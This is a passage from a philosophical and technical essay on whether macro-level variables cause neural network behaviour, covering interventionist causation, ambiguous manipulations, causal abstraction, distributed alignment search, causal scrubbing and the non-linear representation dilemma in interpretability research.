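A single successful patch is compatible with either view, for a reason that came up in the debate about Sophie. The philosopher Laura Franklin-Hall (2016) asked why we should prefer the variable red/non-red to one whose only values are scarlet and cyan. Switching between scarlet and cyan turns the pecking on and off, so neither value contains unnecessary detail. *Proportionality, Determinate Intervention Effects, and High-Level Causation* answers with a theorem. X is a determinate cause of Y if every value of X has one definite effect on Y and at least two values have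 different effects. If X is a determinate cause, so is every finer-grained version of X. The macro-level claim about red/non-red is therefore more informative, because it entails the claim about scarlet/cyan but not the reverse.

(This may seem to contradict List and Menzies, for whom the realiser is often no cause at all. The difference lies in the contrast. "Scarlet rather than cyan" makes a difference to Sophie, while "scarlet rather than some other colour" does not, if the nearest other colour is crimson.)

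The landmark patch is a scarlet/cyan experiment, since it swaps one particular vector for another. If the answer changes from Rome to Paris, the cause could be either that the vector represents a place in Paris or that it contains some pattern specific to the Louvre. To support the macro-level claim, the researcher has to vary the realiser, as List and Menzies' two conditions require. Activations from the Eiffel Tower, Notre-Dame and a little-known Paris museum should all give "Paris", and activations from landmarks elsewhere should not. If only the Louvre vector works, the cause is the Louvre-specific pattern, as in the case of the pigeon that pecks only at crimson.

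### Whether anyone can intervene on a macro-level variable

These tests assume that a researcher can intervene on a macro-level variable. Baumgartner argues in *Interventionist Causal Exclusion and Non-reductive Physicalism* that Woodward's definition of an intervention rules this out. An intervention on M may affect B only through M. But M supervenes on P, so whatever changes M also changes P. P also causes B, and not through M, because P realises M rather than causing it. Anything that changes M therefore affects B by a second path, through P, which the definition forbids. No intervention on M is possible, so M is not a cause in Woodward's sense.

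Baumgartner notes that this argument rests on weaker premises than the classical exclusion argument, because it does not need the principle that one sufficient cause excludes others. His *Interventionism and Epiphenomenalism* uses it against the philosophers Lawrence Shapiro and Elliott Sober, who had defended macro-level causes by appeal to Woodward's theory. In a network, the difficulty is a matter of arithmetic. If M is the sum of two neurons a and b, nobody can raise M while holding a and b fixed.

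Woodward replied that the objection misapplies the demand to hold other causes fixed. That demand makes sense for variables that can vary independently, such as treatment and patients' age in a drug trial. A macro-level variable cannot vary independently of its realiser, so it is a mistake to control for one while testing the other. His amended definition lets an intervention on M change M's supervenience base as well. The conditions about other paths and independent causes now apply only to variables that are not tied to M by supervenience or definition. M causes B if some intervention of this kind would change B.

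Baumgartner still objects that the weakened definition either fails to apply to such cases or makes the causal claims meaningless. His worry is understandable, because if every experiment changes M and P together, no result could show whether M has some influence of its own or P has all of it. Ohmura and colleagues also reject the amendment because, they say, Woodward relaxed the condition merely so that supervening properties could count as causes. They compare an EEG recording with the nerve impulses it summarises. Nobody can change the summary without changing the impulses, so they think the interventionist test does not apply. On their account, a true higher-level cause must be able to change independently of the base, and they sketch a system in which a sequence that selects what the higher level computes follows its own laws.

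A macro-level variable defined as a function of a network's activations would fail that requirement. However, Ohmura and colleagues are asking how a higher level could act on its own base, as when a decision is supposed to alter the neurons that realise it. The researcher who says that the running total causes the answer means that it has an effect in later layers. She claims that the total is all one needs to know about the neurons to predict and change the answer, which doesn't require the total to have an effect beyond theirs. Woodward's amendment gives that claim a meaning. But it allows an intervention on M to change the base without specifying which change to make, and different changes may have different effects.

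### Ambiguous manipulations

Spirtes and Scheines illustrate this problem in *Causal Inference of Ambiguous Manipulations* (2004) with an invented example about cholesterol. Researchers find that people with high total cholesterol tend to get heart disease, so they recommend diets that lower total cholesterol. They do not know that the total combines LDL, which causes heart disease, and HDL, which prevents it. Diets that have the same effect on the total can change LDL and HDL in different proportions. Spirtes and Scheines call a manipulation ambiguous when it sets a variable without determining the values of the underlying causes.

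They give numbers for two versions of the example:

| HDL | LDL | Total cholesterol | Risk of heart disease, version 1 | Risk of heart disease, version 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Low | Low | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| High | Low | Medium | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| Low | High | Medium | 0.8 | 0.3 |
| High | High | High | 0.3 | 0.8 |

In version 1, the effect of setting total cholesterol to medium depends on how one does it. The risk of heart disease is 0.1 if one raises HDL and 0.8 if one raises LDL. A randomised trial would not reveal this problem, because it would measure only the risk under its own drug, and another drug with the same effect on total cholesterol could have the opposite effect on risk. In version 2, the manipulation is just as ambiguous, but its effect on heart disease is determinate, since both ways of reaching medium give a risk of 0.3.

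A manipulation can have a determinate effect on one outcome and an indeterminate effect on another. The example includes a second disease that depends only on HDL, with a risk of 0.9 when HDL is high and 0.2 when it is low. Even in version 2, setting the total to medium has an indeterminate effect on that disease. For a language model, two ways of making the running total 12 might produce the same next token but different explanations if someone asks the model how it got there.

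Observing people without intervening gives yet another figure. Spirtes and Scheines suppose that 20% of the population have high HDL and 40% have high LDL, independently. Among people with medium total cholesterol, about 27% then have the high-HDL combination and 73% the high-LDL one, so in version 1 their average risk is

0.27 × 0.1 + 0.73 × 0.8 ≈ 0.61

Neither drug would produce 0.61. An experimenter could reproduce it only by assigning the two combinations in their natural proportions, and even then the average would not describe any individual. A mean patching effect over many source prompts has the same problem. It may look stable even when half of the patches shift the answer strongly and the other half do nothing.

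### A network with two units

The same thing can happen in a very small network. Suppose two neurons have activations a and b, a researcher is interested in their sum, and the output weights the neurons unequally:

M = a + b

output = 2a + b

In some run a = 1 and b = 2, so M is 3 and the output is 4. The researcher wants to know what happens if M rises to 5. If she raises a from 1 to 3, the output becomes 8, an increase of 4. If she raises b from 2 to 4, the output becomes 6, an increase of 2. Splitting the change equally adds 3. In general, if a changes by d, then b must change by 2 − d, and the output changes by

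2d + (2 − d) = 2 + d

Since d can be any number, raising M from 3 to 5 can have any effect on the output. For example, if d = −5, the output falls by 3.

The condition for a well-defined intervention follows. Let x be the activations that realise M, c everything else in the run that the later layers use, and g the computation from there to the output. To set M to some value m*, the researcher must choose an x with m(x) = m*. Suppose she draws her choices from a set R. The effect of setting M is well defined in context c if and only if, for every two activations x and x′ in R,

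m(x) = m(x′) implies g(x, c) = g(x′, c)

All the realisers she uses for a given value must have the same downstream effect. If the output weights were p for a and q for b, moving an amount d from b to a would change the output by (p − q)d without changing M. If a and b could take any values, M would have a well-defined effect only if p and q were equal.

Restricting R can make the condition hold. Suppose that in natural runs b is always twice a. Then M is 3a, the output is 4a, and M predicts the output perfectly. Copying both neurons from a natural run in which M is 5 gives a = 5/3 and b = 10/3, which raises the output from 4 to 20/3, the same as in that natural run. Adding 2 to a alone, as a steering vector might, raises it to 8 instead.

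But this meets the condition only trivially. With b tied to a, each value of M has exactly one realiser, so no two realisers of the same value could produce different outputs. The natural runs then fit "the output depends on M" and "the output depends on a" equally well. To show that the output depends on the sum, the researcher needs natural runs in which a and b make up the same total in different ways. If there are none, she can predict the output of natural runs from M, but has no evidence that the later layers respond to the sum itself.

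How finely she describes the effect matters too. If the model answers "yes" whenever the output exceeds 5, raising a and raising b both change the answer from "no" to "yes", so the two realisers agree on that measure. They would differ if she measured the logit difference instead. Strict equality is probably unrealistic for a real network. Spirtes and Scheines point out that a determinate effect requires certain parameters to be exactly equal, and standard methods of causal inference assume that this does not happen by chance. Training gives some reason to expect near-equality, since a model that must answer correctly for every way of reaching 12 is under pressure to treat them alike. This reason applies only to the kinds of realiser that occur in training.

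One could also say that the researcher chose the wrong macro-level variable. *Proportionality, Determinate Intervention Effects, and High-Level Causation* discusses causal feature learning, a machine learning method that builds macro-level variables by grouping together all and only the micro-level states that have the same effect. In the two-unit network this gives 2a + b, and every intervention on that variable has a determinate effect on the output. But the method can always produce such a variable. In the landmark example, it would group together every activation that makes the model answer "Paris", and saying that the model was in one of those states explains little about why it gave that answer. A researcher who claims that the cause is the landmark's location needs to identify that variable independently of the effect, for instance by the prompts that produce it.

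She also has to decide which states to include. Franklin-Hall imagined that Sophie would also peck if someone tickled her, and asked why we should not then prefer the even broader variable "red food or tickling". *Proportionality, Determinate Intervention Effects, and High-Level Causation* accepts the broader variable if tickling is among the possibilities under study, but reads the original example as excluding it. In a network, the equivalent of tickling would be an artificial activation that makes the model answer "Paris" by a route that natural runs never use. If R contains every vector one could insert, the most proportional cause of "Paris" includes such activations along with the normal ones. To make a claim about normal causes, she should therefore take the possible states from natural runs, and count an artificial activation as another realiser of the same cause only if there is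 evidence that it works in the same way.

### Goals and agents

This problem is large for researchers who want to know what an AI system is trying to do, because a goal is a macro-level property that can be realised in a great many ways. In *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) trained up to 1,000 small networks, each on one of two classification tasks. They then tested whether a linear or a non-linear classifier could identify a network's task from its raw weights, and both performed at chance. They conclude that so many configurations can realise a goal that most pairs of goals cannot be told apart by examining a system's internals.

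The result shows only that these two classifiers failed to identify a network's task from its weights, and Rajcic and Søgaard acknowledge that the choice of classifier may be to blame. The information is in the weights, because they fix how the network classifies every input. Someone with test data from both tasks could run each network and see which one it solves. The experiment also compares separately trained networks, whereas a patch usually moves an activation within a single network, where the later layers are the same for source and destination. It is therefore a better warning against carrying a "goal vector" from one model to another than against patching within one. Rajcic and Søgaard also suggest that a single system may contain several algorithms for pursuing the same goal, which would be a more serious problem for patching, but the experiment does not test this.

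Rajcic and Søgaard raise a further difficulty about how finely to describe a goal. A mouse that runs towards cheese might want this piece of cheese, any cheese, or relief from hunger, and one can always add another qualification. Difference-making offers a partial answer. If the experimenter swaps the cheese for another kind and the mouse still runs to it, the particular piece did not matter. But each test settles only one qualification, and someone has to choose which alternatives to try. Rajcic and Søgaard infer that no measure of goal-directedness is objective. It seems fairer to say that the answer depends on the set of alternatives, and that the mouse's behaviour determines it once a researcher has fixed that set.

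In *Can AI systems have free will?*, List (2025) applies the account he developed with Menzies to AI systems. His three conditions for free will are intentional agency, having alternatives to choose from, and causal control. An agent has causal control if its intentional states are the difference-making causes of its actions. On his criterion, an AI system can count as controlling what it does if its actions are sometimes better explained by its goals and representations than by its low-level microstates. He does not test it on any particular model.

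List supports the idea with a comparison to people. Giving someone information or a motive usually changes their behaviour more effectively than acting on their brain, and he thinks neural states are too specific to serve as "control variables", quantities one can adjust to change behaviour systematically. With a language model, a researcher can intervene on every neuron, and steering vectors do change behaviour systematically. This need not count against List, because a steering vector shifts a weighted combination of thousands of neurons. Many different patterns of neuron values give that combination the same value, so the combination is itself a macro-level variable, like a + b. To establish that this variable is the model's goal, the researcher would have to show that different neuron patterns realising the supposed goal lead to the same actions, and that the goal makes this difference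 in natural runs.

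## Causal abstraction as a test of sameness at the macro level

To show that a macro-level variable causes a model's behaviour, a researcher has to specify which neuron values count as the same macro-level state, then check whether those values have the same effect on the behaviour. Causal abstraction is a mathematical framework for doing both. The researcher compares the network with a simpler causal model, such as an algorithm a person could write down, and tests whether changing a variable in the simpler model has the same effect as changing the corresponding part of the network.

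### The definition

Call the network L, for low-level, and the algorithm H, for high-level. A map τ translates states of the network into states of the algorithm, for example from a vector of neuron values to "the running total is 9". A second map ω translates interventions on the network into interventions on the algorithm. Let Run(L) be all the values that L computes in a run, and let L_i be the network under intervention i. Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, state the condition in one equation:

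τ(Run(L_i)) = Run(H_ω(i))

Causal abstraction compares a network L with an algorithm H over an agreed set of interventions. For each intervention i, one result comes from intervening on the network, running it and translating the outcome into the algorithm's terms. The other comes from translating i into the algorithm's terms and running the algorithm with it. H is a causal abstraction of L if the two results match for every i in the set.

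Suppose two interventions insert different neuron values but translate into the same change to the algorithm. The right-hand side is then the same for both, so the left-hand side must be too. The two-unit network violated this condition because raising the sum by 2 had a different effect depending on which neuron was raised. Causal abstraction imposes this condition on every variable of the algorithm at once.

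The equation does not specify which interventions belong to the set. If the researcher includes only interventions that copy values from other runs, a perfect match does not show whether the equation holds for a steering vector that produces values no run would contain. It also does not specify which maps τ are acceptable, and most of the controversy has been about that.

The idea is older than its use on language models. In 2017 Paul Rubenstein and colleagues published a version of the equation, called "exact transformation", to define when two causal models with different amounts of detail are consistent. In 2019 Sander Beckers and Joseph Halpern defined a stricter notion, constructive abstraction, in which each high-level variable has its own group of low-level variables, and these groups don't overlap. Neural networks rarely satisfy this if the low-level variables are neurons, because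 one neuron often helps to represent several things. *Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2025) extended the theory to interventions that modify a mechanism instead of replacing it, so that the theory covers quantities spread over overlapping sets of neurons.

### Swapping one variable in a network that adds

A blog post from the Stanford AI Lab explains the basic experiment with a network that adds three numbers. Suppose the network always gets the sum right. A researcher suspects that it adds the first two numbers and then the third, which gives the algorithm

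S = x + y

output = S + z

She tests this with an interchange intervention, which is activation patching carried out on the algorithm and the network in parallel. Take (1, 2, 3) as the base input and (4, 5, 6) as the source input. In the algorithm, S is 3 for the base and 9 for the source. Replacing the base's S with the source's gives

4 + 5 + 3 = 12

She then takes the part of the network that she believes holds S and copies its values from the source run into the base run. If the network outputs 12, that is some evidence that she is right, because a patch that did nothing would leave the output at the base run's 6, and one that copied everything would raise it to the source run's 15.

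The usual score over many such swaps is interchange intervention accuracy, or IIA. For N pairs of base and source inputs,

IIA = (1/N) Σ 1[patched network's answer = patched algorithm's answer]

where 1[…] is 1 if the statement in brackets is true and 0 otherwise. A network can be perfect at its task and still have a low IIA, because it may reach the right answers in some other way. The score also needs a baseline. If S can only be true or false, and base and source agree on it half the time, then half of the swaps should change nothing. A patch to an irrelevant part of the network would get these right, so for a yes/no answer an IIA of about 0.5 is no evidence at all.

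### Distributed alignment search

Often no single neuron holds the variable. Here is a made-up network with two hidden neurons that adds correctly:

h₁ = 0.6S + 0.8z

h₂ = 0.8S − 0.6z

output = 1.4h₁ + 0.2h₂

The hidden activations are (4.2, 0.6) for the base and (10.2, 3.6) for the source. Copying h₁ alone gives 14.4, copying h₂ alone gives 6.6, and copying both gives 15. No choice of neurons yields 12, so the researcher might conclude that her hypothesis is wrong. But consider the coordinates

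u = 0.6h₁ + 0.8h₂

v = 0.8h₁ − 0.6h₂

Substituting shows that u equals S and v equals z. If she replaces the base's u with 9, leaves v at 3 and converts back to neurons, she gets (7.8, 5.4), and the output is 12. A natural run on (4, 5, 3) produces the same activations, so the patch recreates a natural state exactly in this small network, although this is not guaranteed in a larger one.

Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, introduced distributed alignment search (DAS) to find such coordinates automatically. Let h_b and h_s be the base and source activations at some layer. Let R be an orthogonal matrix, which rotates (and possibly reflects) the space of activations without stretching it, and let P be the operation that keeps the first k coordinates and sets the rest to zero. The patched activation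 is

h* = R⁻¹[(I − P)R h_b + P R h_s]

The formula rotates both activations, takes the first k coordinates from the source and the others from the base, and rotates back. If the algorithm has several variables, each gets its own block of coordinates, which may come from its own source input. The procedure is then:

1. Write down the algorithm and choose a layer and a number of dimensions k.
2. Draw many pairs of inputs, and use the algorithm to work out the answer y* that should follow each swap.
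3. Run the network on both inputs, form h*, and let the later layers finish the computation.
4. Adjust R by gradient descent to make y* more likely, keeping the network's own weights fixed.
5. Measure IIA on pairs that played no part in the training.

Step 4 minimises the cross-entropy loss

loss(R) = −Σ log p(y* | base input, h_b replaced by h*)

where p is the probability that the patched network gives to the answer y*. Researchers have since varied the recipe. *Emergent Symbol-like Number Variables in Artificial Neural Networks* (2025) repeats the training for different values of k and keeps the best result, while the method in *Interpretability at Scale* (2023) learns the number of dimensions along with R. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) describes a more general form in which any invertible function can take the place of the rotation.

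DAS trains R so that patching produces the answers the hypothesis predicts. It therefore finds a subspace that can be made to act like S. It doesn't test what that subspace does in natural runs, and a patch could score highly by working through a pathway that is inactive in those runs.

The test can still reject hypotheses. Geiger, Wu and colleagues trained a small network to judge whether two pairs of objects show the same relation. It should answer "true" to (A, A, B, B), where both pairs match, and to (A, B, C, D), where neither does, but "false" to (A, B, C, C). They then tested several algorithms that the network might implement. In the first hidden layer, the algorithm that checks each pair and then compares the results reached an IIA of 1.00, while the best match found by searching over groups of neurons reached 0.60. An algorithm that carries the first object forward unchanged stayed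 at about 0.5, the score expected from an irrelevant subspace. (These are the best of three runs, and the scores come from the pairs on which R was trained.) By the third layer, the first algorithm had also fallen to about 0.5.

### Causal scrubbing

An interchange intervention changes a variable and checks for the predicted change in the output. Causal scrubbing, a related test from 2022, swaps activations in a way that should leave the output alone. Chan, Garriga-Alonso and colleagues, in *Rigorously Testing Interpretability Hypotheses Using Causal Scrubbing*, offer it as a way to measure how well a hypothesis accounts for the information at every part of a model. For the hypothesis that u carries S and v carries z, it works like this:

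1. Pick an input from the dataset, say (4, 5, 6).
2. For each part that the hypothesis interprets, draw another input with the same value of the relevant variable. For u this could be (2, 7, 1), since 2 + 7 is also 9. For v it could be (0, 3, 6), which has the same z.
3. For each part that the hypothesis treats as irrelevant, draw an input at random.
4. Build the network's state from the activations of these different runs and let it finish. If the hypothesis covers several layers, start at the output and work backwards, making fresh draws for whatever feeds into each part.
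5. Repeat for many inputs and compare the average loss with that of the untouched network.

In the example u is still 9 and v is still 6, so the output should still be 15. Researchers usually report the result as the share of the loss recovered,

recovered = (L random − L scrubbed) / (L random − L normal)

where L random is the loss after shuffling the network's outputs among the inputs. If u also contained information about x that the later layers used, the activation from (2, 7, 1) would shift the output and the score would drop.

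Causal scrubbing is in one respect a more direct test of sameness than interchange interventions. It varies the realiser while holding the macro-level state fixed, as List and Menzies' conditions require, and uses only activations that natural runs have produced (though not necessarily together). However, it catches only hypotheses that omit information the network uses, and misses those that include information the network ignores. Suppose the hypothesis were that u encodes the exact pair (x, y), when the network keeps only the sum. Only inputs with the same x and y would count as equivalent, so the swaps would hardly change anything and the hypothesis would pass. Interchange interventions would catch this error, because no patch could swap x alone.

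### The non-linear representation dilemma

DAS normally restricts R to rotations, but nothing in the definition of causal abstraction requires this. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that without some such restriction the test is empty. If the researcher may use any invertible map at each layer, then any algorithm for a task is a causal abstraction of any network that meets five conditions:

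- The set of possible inputs is countable, as the set of all finite texts is.
- No two inputs produce the same activations at any layer.
- At every layer, each possible answer has some activation from which the rest of the network would produce it.
- The network has enough neurons, in a suitable order, to give each of the algorithm's variables its own, with at least one to spare in every layer.
- The network solves the task.

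These conditions are mild. Sutter and colleagues prove that a transformer with random weights satisfies the second condition with probability 1 if one ignores rounding, and they argue that the rest are reasonable in practice.

The proof uses the fact that every input leaves a distinct activation, so an invertible map φ can calculate from the activation what value S would have in the algorithm. φ puts that value in one coordinate and the rest of the information in the others. After the swap, φ⁻¹ turns the new combination of coordinates back into an activation. Since every answer is reachable, φ⁻¹ can be defined to return an activation from which the network gives the algorithm's answer. The two maps then carry out the algorithm, and the network contributes little beyond its ability to produce each possible answer.

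The theorem shows only that such maps exist, so Sutter and colleagues also tried to learn them. They used prompts such as "Juana and Kristi found a mango. Kristi gave it to", which a model should continue with "Juana". Their algorithm had a single intermediate variable, whether the names come in the order ABAB or ABBA. For φ they trained a reversible neural network with up to eight layers, and applied it to the middle layer of Pythia language models with 31 to 410 million parameters. IIA reached 100% with randomly initialised models of every size. The 410-million-parameter model begins to learn the task only at around training step 3,000, but its IIA with the eight-layer map was nearly perfect at every checkpoint. Untrained models don't solve the task, so these results go beyond the theorem, which assumes that the model does.

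Sutter and colleagues also repeated the experiment with pairs of objects. With rotations, IIA dropped in the third layer, as Geiger, Wu and colleagues had found. With the non-linear map, it stayed near its maximum in all layers, so the apparent finding that the network holds the two comparisons mainly in its early layers depended on the type of map. The exception was the algorithm that carries the first object forward, for which IIA stayed at around 50% even with the non-linear map, although the theorem guarantees that a perfect map exists. When Sutter and colleagues cut the training set from 1.28 million examples to 1,000, the map fitted those with more than 99% accuracy, which suggests that the perfect map is too complicated for a network of this size to learn from more data.

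An untrained model has no normal mechanism for choosing between Juana and Kristi. A perfect score on such a model is therefore a clear case of control without a normal cause. The researcher can set the output as she likes, but the structure that makes this possible is in her map. Restricting φ to linear maps may hide variables that a network encodes non-linearly, but lifting the restriction lets almost everything pass. Sutter and colleagues know of no principled compromise. They point out that researchers faced the same trade-off between complexity and accuracy in an earlier debate about probes (classifiers trained to read information from activations) and never resolved it.

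### Restricting the map and testing it on new inputs

The most common reply is to keep the map linear. One reason is that the blocks of a transformer begin by multiplying activations (after rescaling) by matrices of weights, so later layers can read a linear feature directly but would need further computation to extract a strongly non-linear one. Geiger, Harding and Icard also report that nobody has yet found a causal variable with a non-linear representation in a pretrained large language model, although small recurrent networks do contain some. Most researchers have searched only with linear methods, however, which weakens this evidence. In *Theoretical Linguistics Constrains Hypothesis-Driven Causal Abstraction in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Salhan and Voudouris propose a restriction from outside the network, allowing only subspaces that fit the rules of descriptive linguistics.

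The results for the Pythia models give linear maps some support. On the names task, the maps' IIA rose roughly in step with the 410-million-parameter model's performance and came close to perfect only at the end of training. But it was sometimes higher than the model's accuracy, so even a linear map may learn part of the task itself. Geiger, Wu and colleagues had seen a similar effect in random networks on the objects task. DAS failed when the hidden layer was small, but IIA rose once the layer was orders of magnitude wider than the 16-dimensional input. Linearity is therefore only a partial safeguard, and it is sensible to run the same search on an untrained copy of the network. On the names task, the eight-layer map scores just as well on the untrained copy, so its success with the trained model is not evidence of what the model learned.

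A stricter test uses inputs that have less in common with the map's training data. In the main experiment, the test sentences were new to the map but the names in them were not. When Sutter and colleagues tested on entirely different names, the map no longer worked on the untrained 410-million-parameter model. On the trained model, the non-linear map still scored perfectly and the linear one fairly well. The map for the untrained model had presumably learned which activations make that model print particular names, while the trained model distinguishes the two orders in a way that applies to any name. This test is probably the best answer to the dilemma so far, because it separates the trained model from the untrained one without assuming that representations are linear. But it covers only one task and one model, and researchers have to guess what a map could have memorised to choose inputs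 that would reveal it.

Geiger, Harding and Icard respond to the theorem differently. They compare it to a puzzle in the philosophy of mind: Hilary Putnam and John Searle argued that on a loose enough definition, almost any physical object implements almost any computation. Their own example is a small circuit that receives four inputs and computes whether the first two match if and only if the last two do. It has two intermediate variables. D₁ records whether the first two inputs match, but has no effect on anything. D₂ is the final answer, which the circuit computes in one step from all four inputs and copies to the output. Now define B₂ as "D₁ and D₂ are equal". The pair (D₁, B₂) contains the same information as (D₁, D₂), and B₂ records whether the last two inputs match. Under this description, the circuit is an instance of the two-step algorithm that checks each pair and compares the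 results. To change the first comparison while leaving the second alone, one has to fix D₁ and also rewire D₂ so that it depends only on the last two inputs.

They are inclined to accept that this circuit implements the two-step algorithm, at least for the purpose of explaining one precisely specified behaviour. On Woodward's view, a good causal explanation identifies ways to manipulate the outcome, and the redescription does this. They also see the theorem as partly good news, because its proof shows how to control a network through concepts people understand. They add that the manipulations may be too complex to carry out, and cite the trouble Sutter and colleagues had in finding them. Sutter and colleagues did have trouble with the algorithm that carries the first object forward, but their search mostly succeeded for the other algorithms.

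Their defence depends on what the explanation is for. Researchers usually want to know what a system will do in cases they have not tried, and for this purpose Geiger, Harding and Icard also require the algorithm to be encoded "via vehicles native to how the system works". Suppose a child passes the matching test with shapes and faces. If she really checks each pair and compares the results, she should also pass when the second pair consists of arrows, as long as she can tell up from down. A contrived redescription of some other process gives no reason to expect this. As evidence that linear maps can find such encodings, they cite 2025 work by Huang and colleagues, who used variables located this way to predict how language models would behave on altered versions of a task, such as a question about prices in Turkish lira instead of Canadian dollars.

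They concede much of what a sceptic about normal causes would want. On their account, a match between algorithm and network is enough for control, but a claim about the process the network relies on needs a further argument about the map. Generalisation is good evidence for such a claim, but it is not the same thing, since a model could use an algorithm natively on a narrow range of inputs and something else on all others.

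### Incompatible explanations that pass the same test

Restricting the map to rotations does not always single out one algorithm. Take another made-up network for adding, with three hidden neurons that simply hold x, y and z, and an output that sums them in one step. No part of it adds x and y first. Yet the coordinate

u = (x + y)/√2

passes the test for S perfectly. Replacing the base's u with the source's shifts the first two neurons by equal amounts until they add up to the source's total. With the inputs from before, (1, 2, 3) becomes (4, 5, 3), and the output is 12. The same holds for every other pair of inputs, so IIA is 100%. By symmetry, so is the score for an algorithm that adds y and z first, and for one that adds x and z first.

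Testing a finer variable can expose this. In the three-neuron network, swapping x alone can give the right answer, which shows that the network has not yet merged x with y. This is impossible in the earlier two-neuron network, because only the sum is left. Geiger, Wu and colleagues ran this kind of check on both of their models. In the network that compares pairs of objects, they could not find the identity of the first object inside the subspace for "the first pair matches", so the network seems to have computed the relation by that point. The other model was BERT, an older Google language model. They had trained it to judge whether one sentence implies another that differs in a single word, as "in a taxi" implies "in a car". A subspace in layer 9 reached an IIA of 100% for the variable "the first word entails the second", but it split almost perfectly into one part for each word, with an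 IIA of up to 98%. The subspace that had seemed to represent entailment therefore represented the two words separately, and the model used them to work out entailment later.

In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) measured how common such ambiguity is in networks small enough to search exhaustively. One network had two hidden layers of three neurons and computed XOR, which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. XOR can be built from simpler operations in many ways, such as checking that at least one input is true and that not both are, or checking separately for each of the two cases in which only one is true. Méloux and colleagues tested two candidate algorithms and found 159 ways to map them onto the network with perfect IIA, including some for each algorithm. They also worked in the opposite direction, starting with circuits, which are parts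 of the network that still compute XOR when everything else is removed. They found 85 circuits, with an average of about 536 ways to interpret each circuit's neurons as logic gates.

The totals probably exaggerate the disagreement. Adding a nearly idle neuron to a working circuit can produce another working circuit, and many of the interpretations may differ only in the label given to one gate. The circuit search also tests sufficiency with the rest of the network switched off, which is not how the network normally runs. The perfect scores for both algorithms are more serious, because the two algorithms give different accounts of the steps between input and output.

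Méloux and colleagues allow that any working explanation may do for prediction and control, and note that physicists get identical predictions from the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations of mechanics. A claim about the normal mechanism is harder to defend on those grounds, because it implies that the rival accounts are wrong. In their experiments, choosing the simplest explanation still left more than one candidate. They see more promise in requiring an explanation to account for the components it leaves out. For the XOR network, a researcher would then have to show why the neurons outside her circuit make no difference when the whole network is running. Few of the 85 circuits could be expected to meet that requirement at the same time.

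It is unclear how far the problem extends to language models. As Méloux and colleagues enlarged the hidden layers from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to about 910,000, and the median number of perfect mappings rose from 8 to 3,700. Training a network on more logic gates at once reduced the number of explanations, at least up to about four gates, perhaps because the network then had less spare capacity. Language models are far larger than these networks but also perform far more tasks with the same weights, and the experiments do not show which effect would dominate.

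## When a copied or shifted activation matches a natural one

One kind of patch cannot fail, because copying a layer's residual stream at every token position makes the rest of the computation identical to the source run. If a researcher does this after layer 10, with the Louvre run as the source and the Colosseum run as the destination, the model is certain to answer "Paris". (The prompts need the same number of tokens, or the positions will not line up.)

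This success shows very little. The same copy works after layer 5 or layer 30, so it is not evidence of where the model looks up the landmark's city. It even works in a network with random weights, which would repeat its output on the Louvre prompt. After the last attention block, a much smaller copy is also guaranteed to work. The next-token scores then depend only on the vector at the final position, so copying that vector reproduces the answer whatever mechanism produced it.

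The match also lasts for only one token. When the model continues the text, the layers below the patch still attend to the destination prompt, so the vector for the new token "Paris" mixes information about the Colosseum from those layers with information about the Louvre from the later ones. This would not happen in a run on either prompt. The researcher could prevent it by patching every new token as well, but that would only replay the source run. Copying before the first layer also avoids the mixing, because it amounts to changing the prompt.

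### Partial patches and new combinations

To learn about the mechanism, a researcher has to copy only part of the source run's internal state into the destination run, such as one position, one attention head, or one subspace of an activation. The rest of the network stays as it was in the destination run, and the measured effect may depend on it. Suppose the output is the product of two components, a × b, with a = 1 and b = 1 in the destination run and a = 3 and b = 2 in the source run. Copying a alone raises the output from 1 to 3. If b had already been 2, the same change would have raised the output from 2 to 6. *The Curse of Multiple Mediators* (Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues, 2026) shows that the standard estimate of a component's effect includes interactions like this one. It proves that these interactions grow with the distance between the original and the patched activation,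 and are negligible where the model is nearly linear between the two.

A partial patch can also create an activation that no natural run contains. Grant, Han and colleagues prove this for a simple case in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*. Suppose the natural activations for some class of inputs fill a disc with centre c and radius r. Take a source activation at the right-hand edge, c + (r, 0), and a destination activation at the top edge, c + (0, r). Copying the first coordinate from source to destination gives

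h* = c + (r, r)

and its distance from the centre is

√(r² + r²) = r√2 ≈ 1.41r

Both original activations were natural, but the patched one lies well outside the disc. If activations are spread evenly over the disc, only about 9% of random patches end up outside it.

By the general theorem, patches always stay inside a set of activations if and only if the set contains every combination of the values its coordinates take individually. A convex set (one without dents or holes) meets this condition only if it is a box with sides parallel to the axes, so balls, ellipsoids and tilted boxes fail. For DAS, these are the rotated axes. In the adding network with two hidden neurons, the patch that replaced S produced exactly the activations of a natural run on (4, 5, 3), because any value of S can occur with any value of z. Variables in ordinary text are seldom so independent. For instance, a landmark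 in Paris is more likely to have a French name, so a patch that changes only the city may produce a combination that is rare or never occurs.

### How far real interventions diverge

Grant and colleagues measured the divergence that three common methods produce in language models. One was mean-difference patching, which adds the difference between two average activations and so is steering with α = 1. They tested a version meant to change which attribute a model links to which entity in its prompt.

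The other two methods were sparse autoencoders and Boundless DAS, which learns the size of the subspace along with the rotation. A sparse autoencoder is a separate network trained to describe each activation with a few active features from a large dictionary, and to rebuild the activation from that description. Researchers often change a feature and put the rebuilt activation back into the model, but Grant and colleagues only compared the rebuilt activations with the originals, without changing any features.

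Their main measure was the earth mover's distance, the smallest average distance that the points of one cloud must move to turn it into another. As a baseline, they measured the distance between natural activations and other natural activations. All three methods produced distances above this baseline, including methods that had controlled the model's answers accurately. They say this does not make the methods or their conclusions wrong. Some experiments move activations much further from natural values, such as one they cite that multiplied features by up to 15.

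Other interventions stay closer to natural activations. *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* (2026) steered, patched and added noise to activations in Gemma 3, a Google model, to study how the model arrives at the confidence it states in its answers. The changed activations had a cosine similarity of more than 0.99 with the originals, where 1 means the same direction, and their lengths were within 10%. However, 90% of pairs of natural activations at those positions had similarities between 0.997 and 1.000, so cosine similarity hardly distinguishes one activation from another there.

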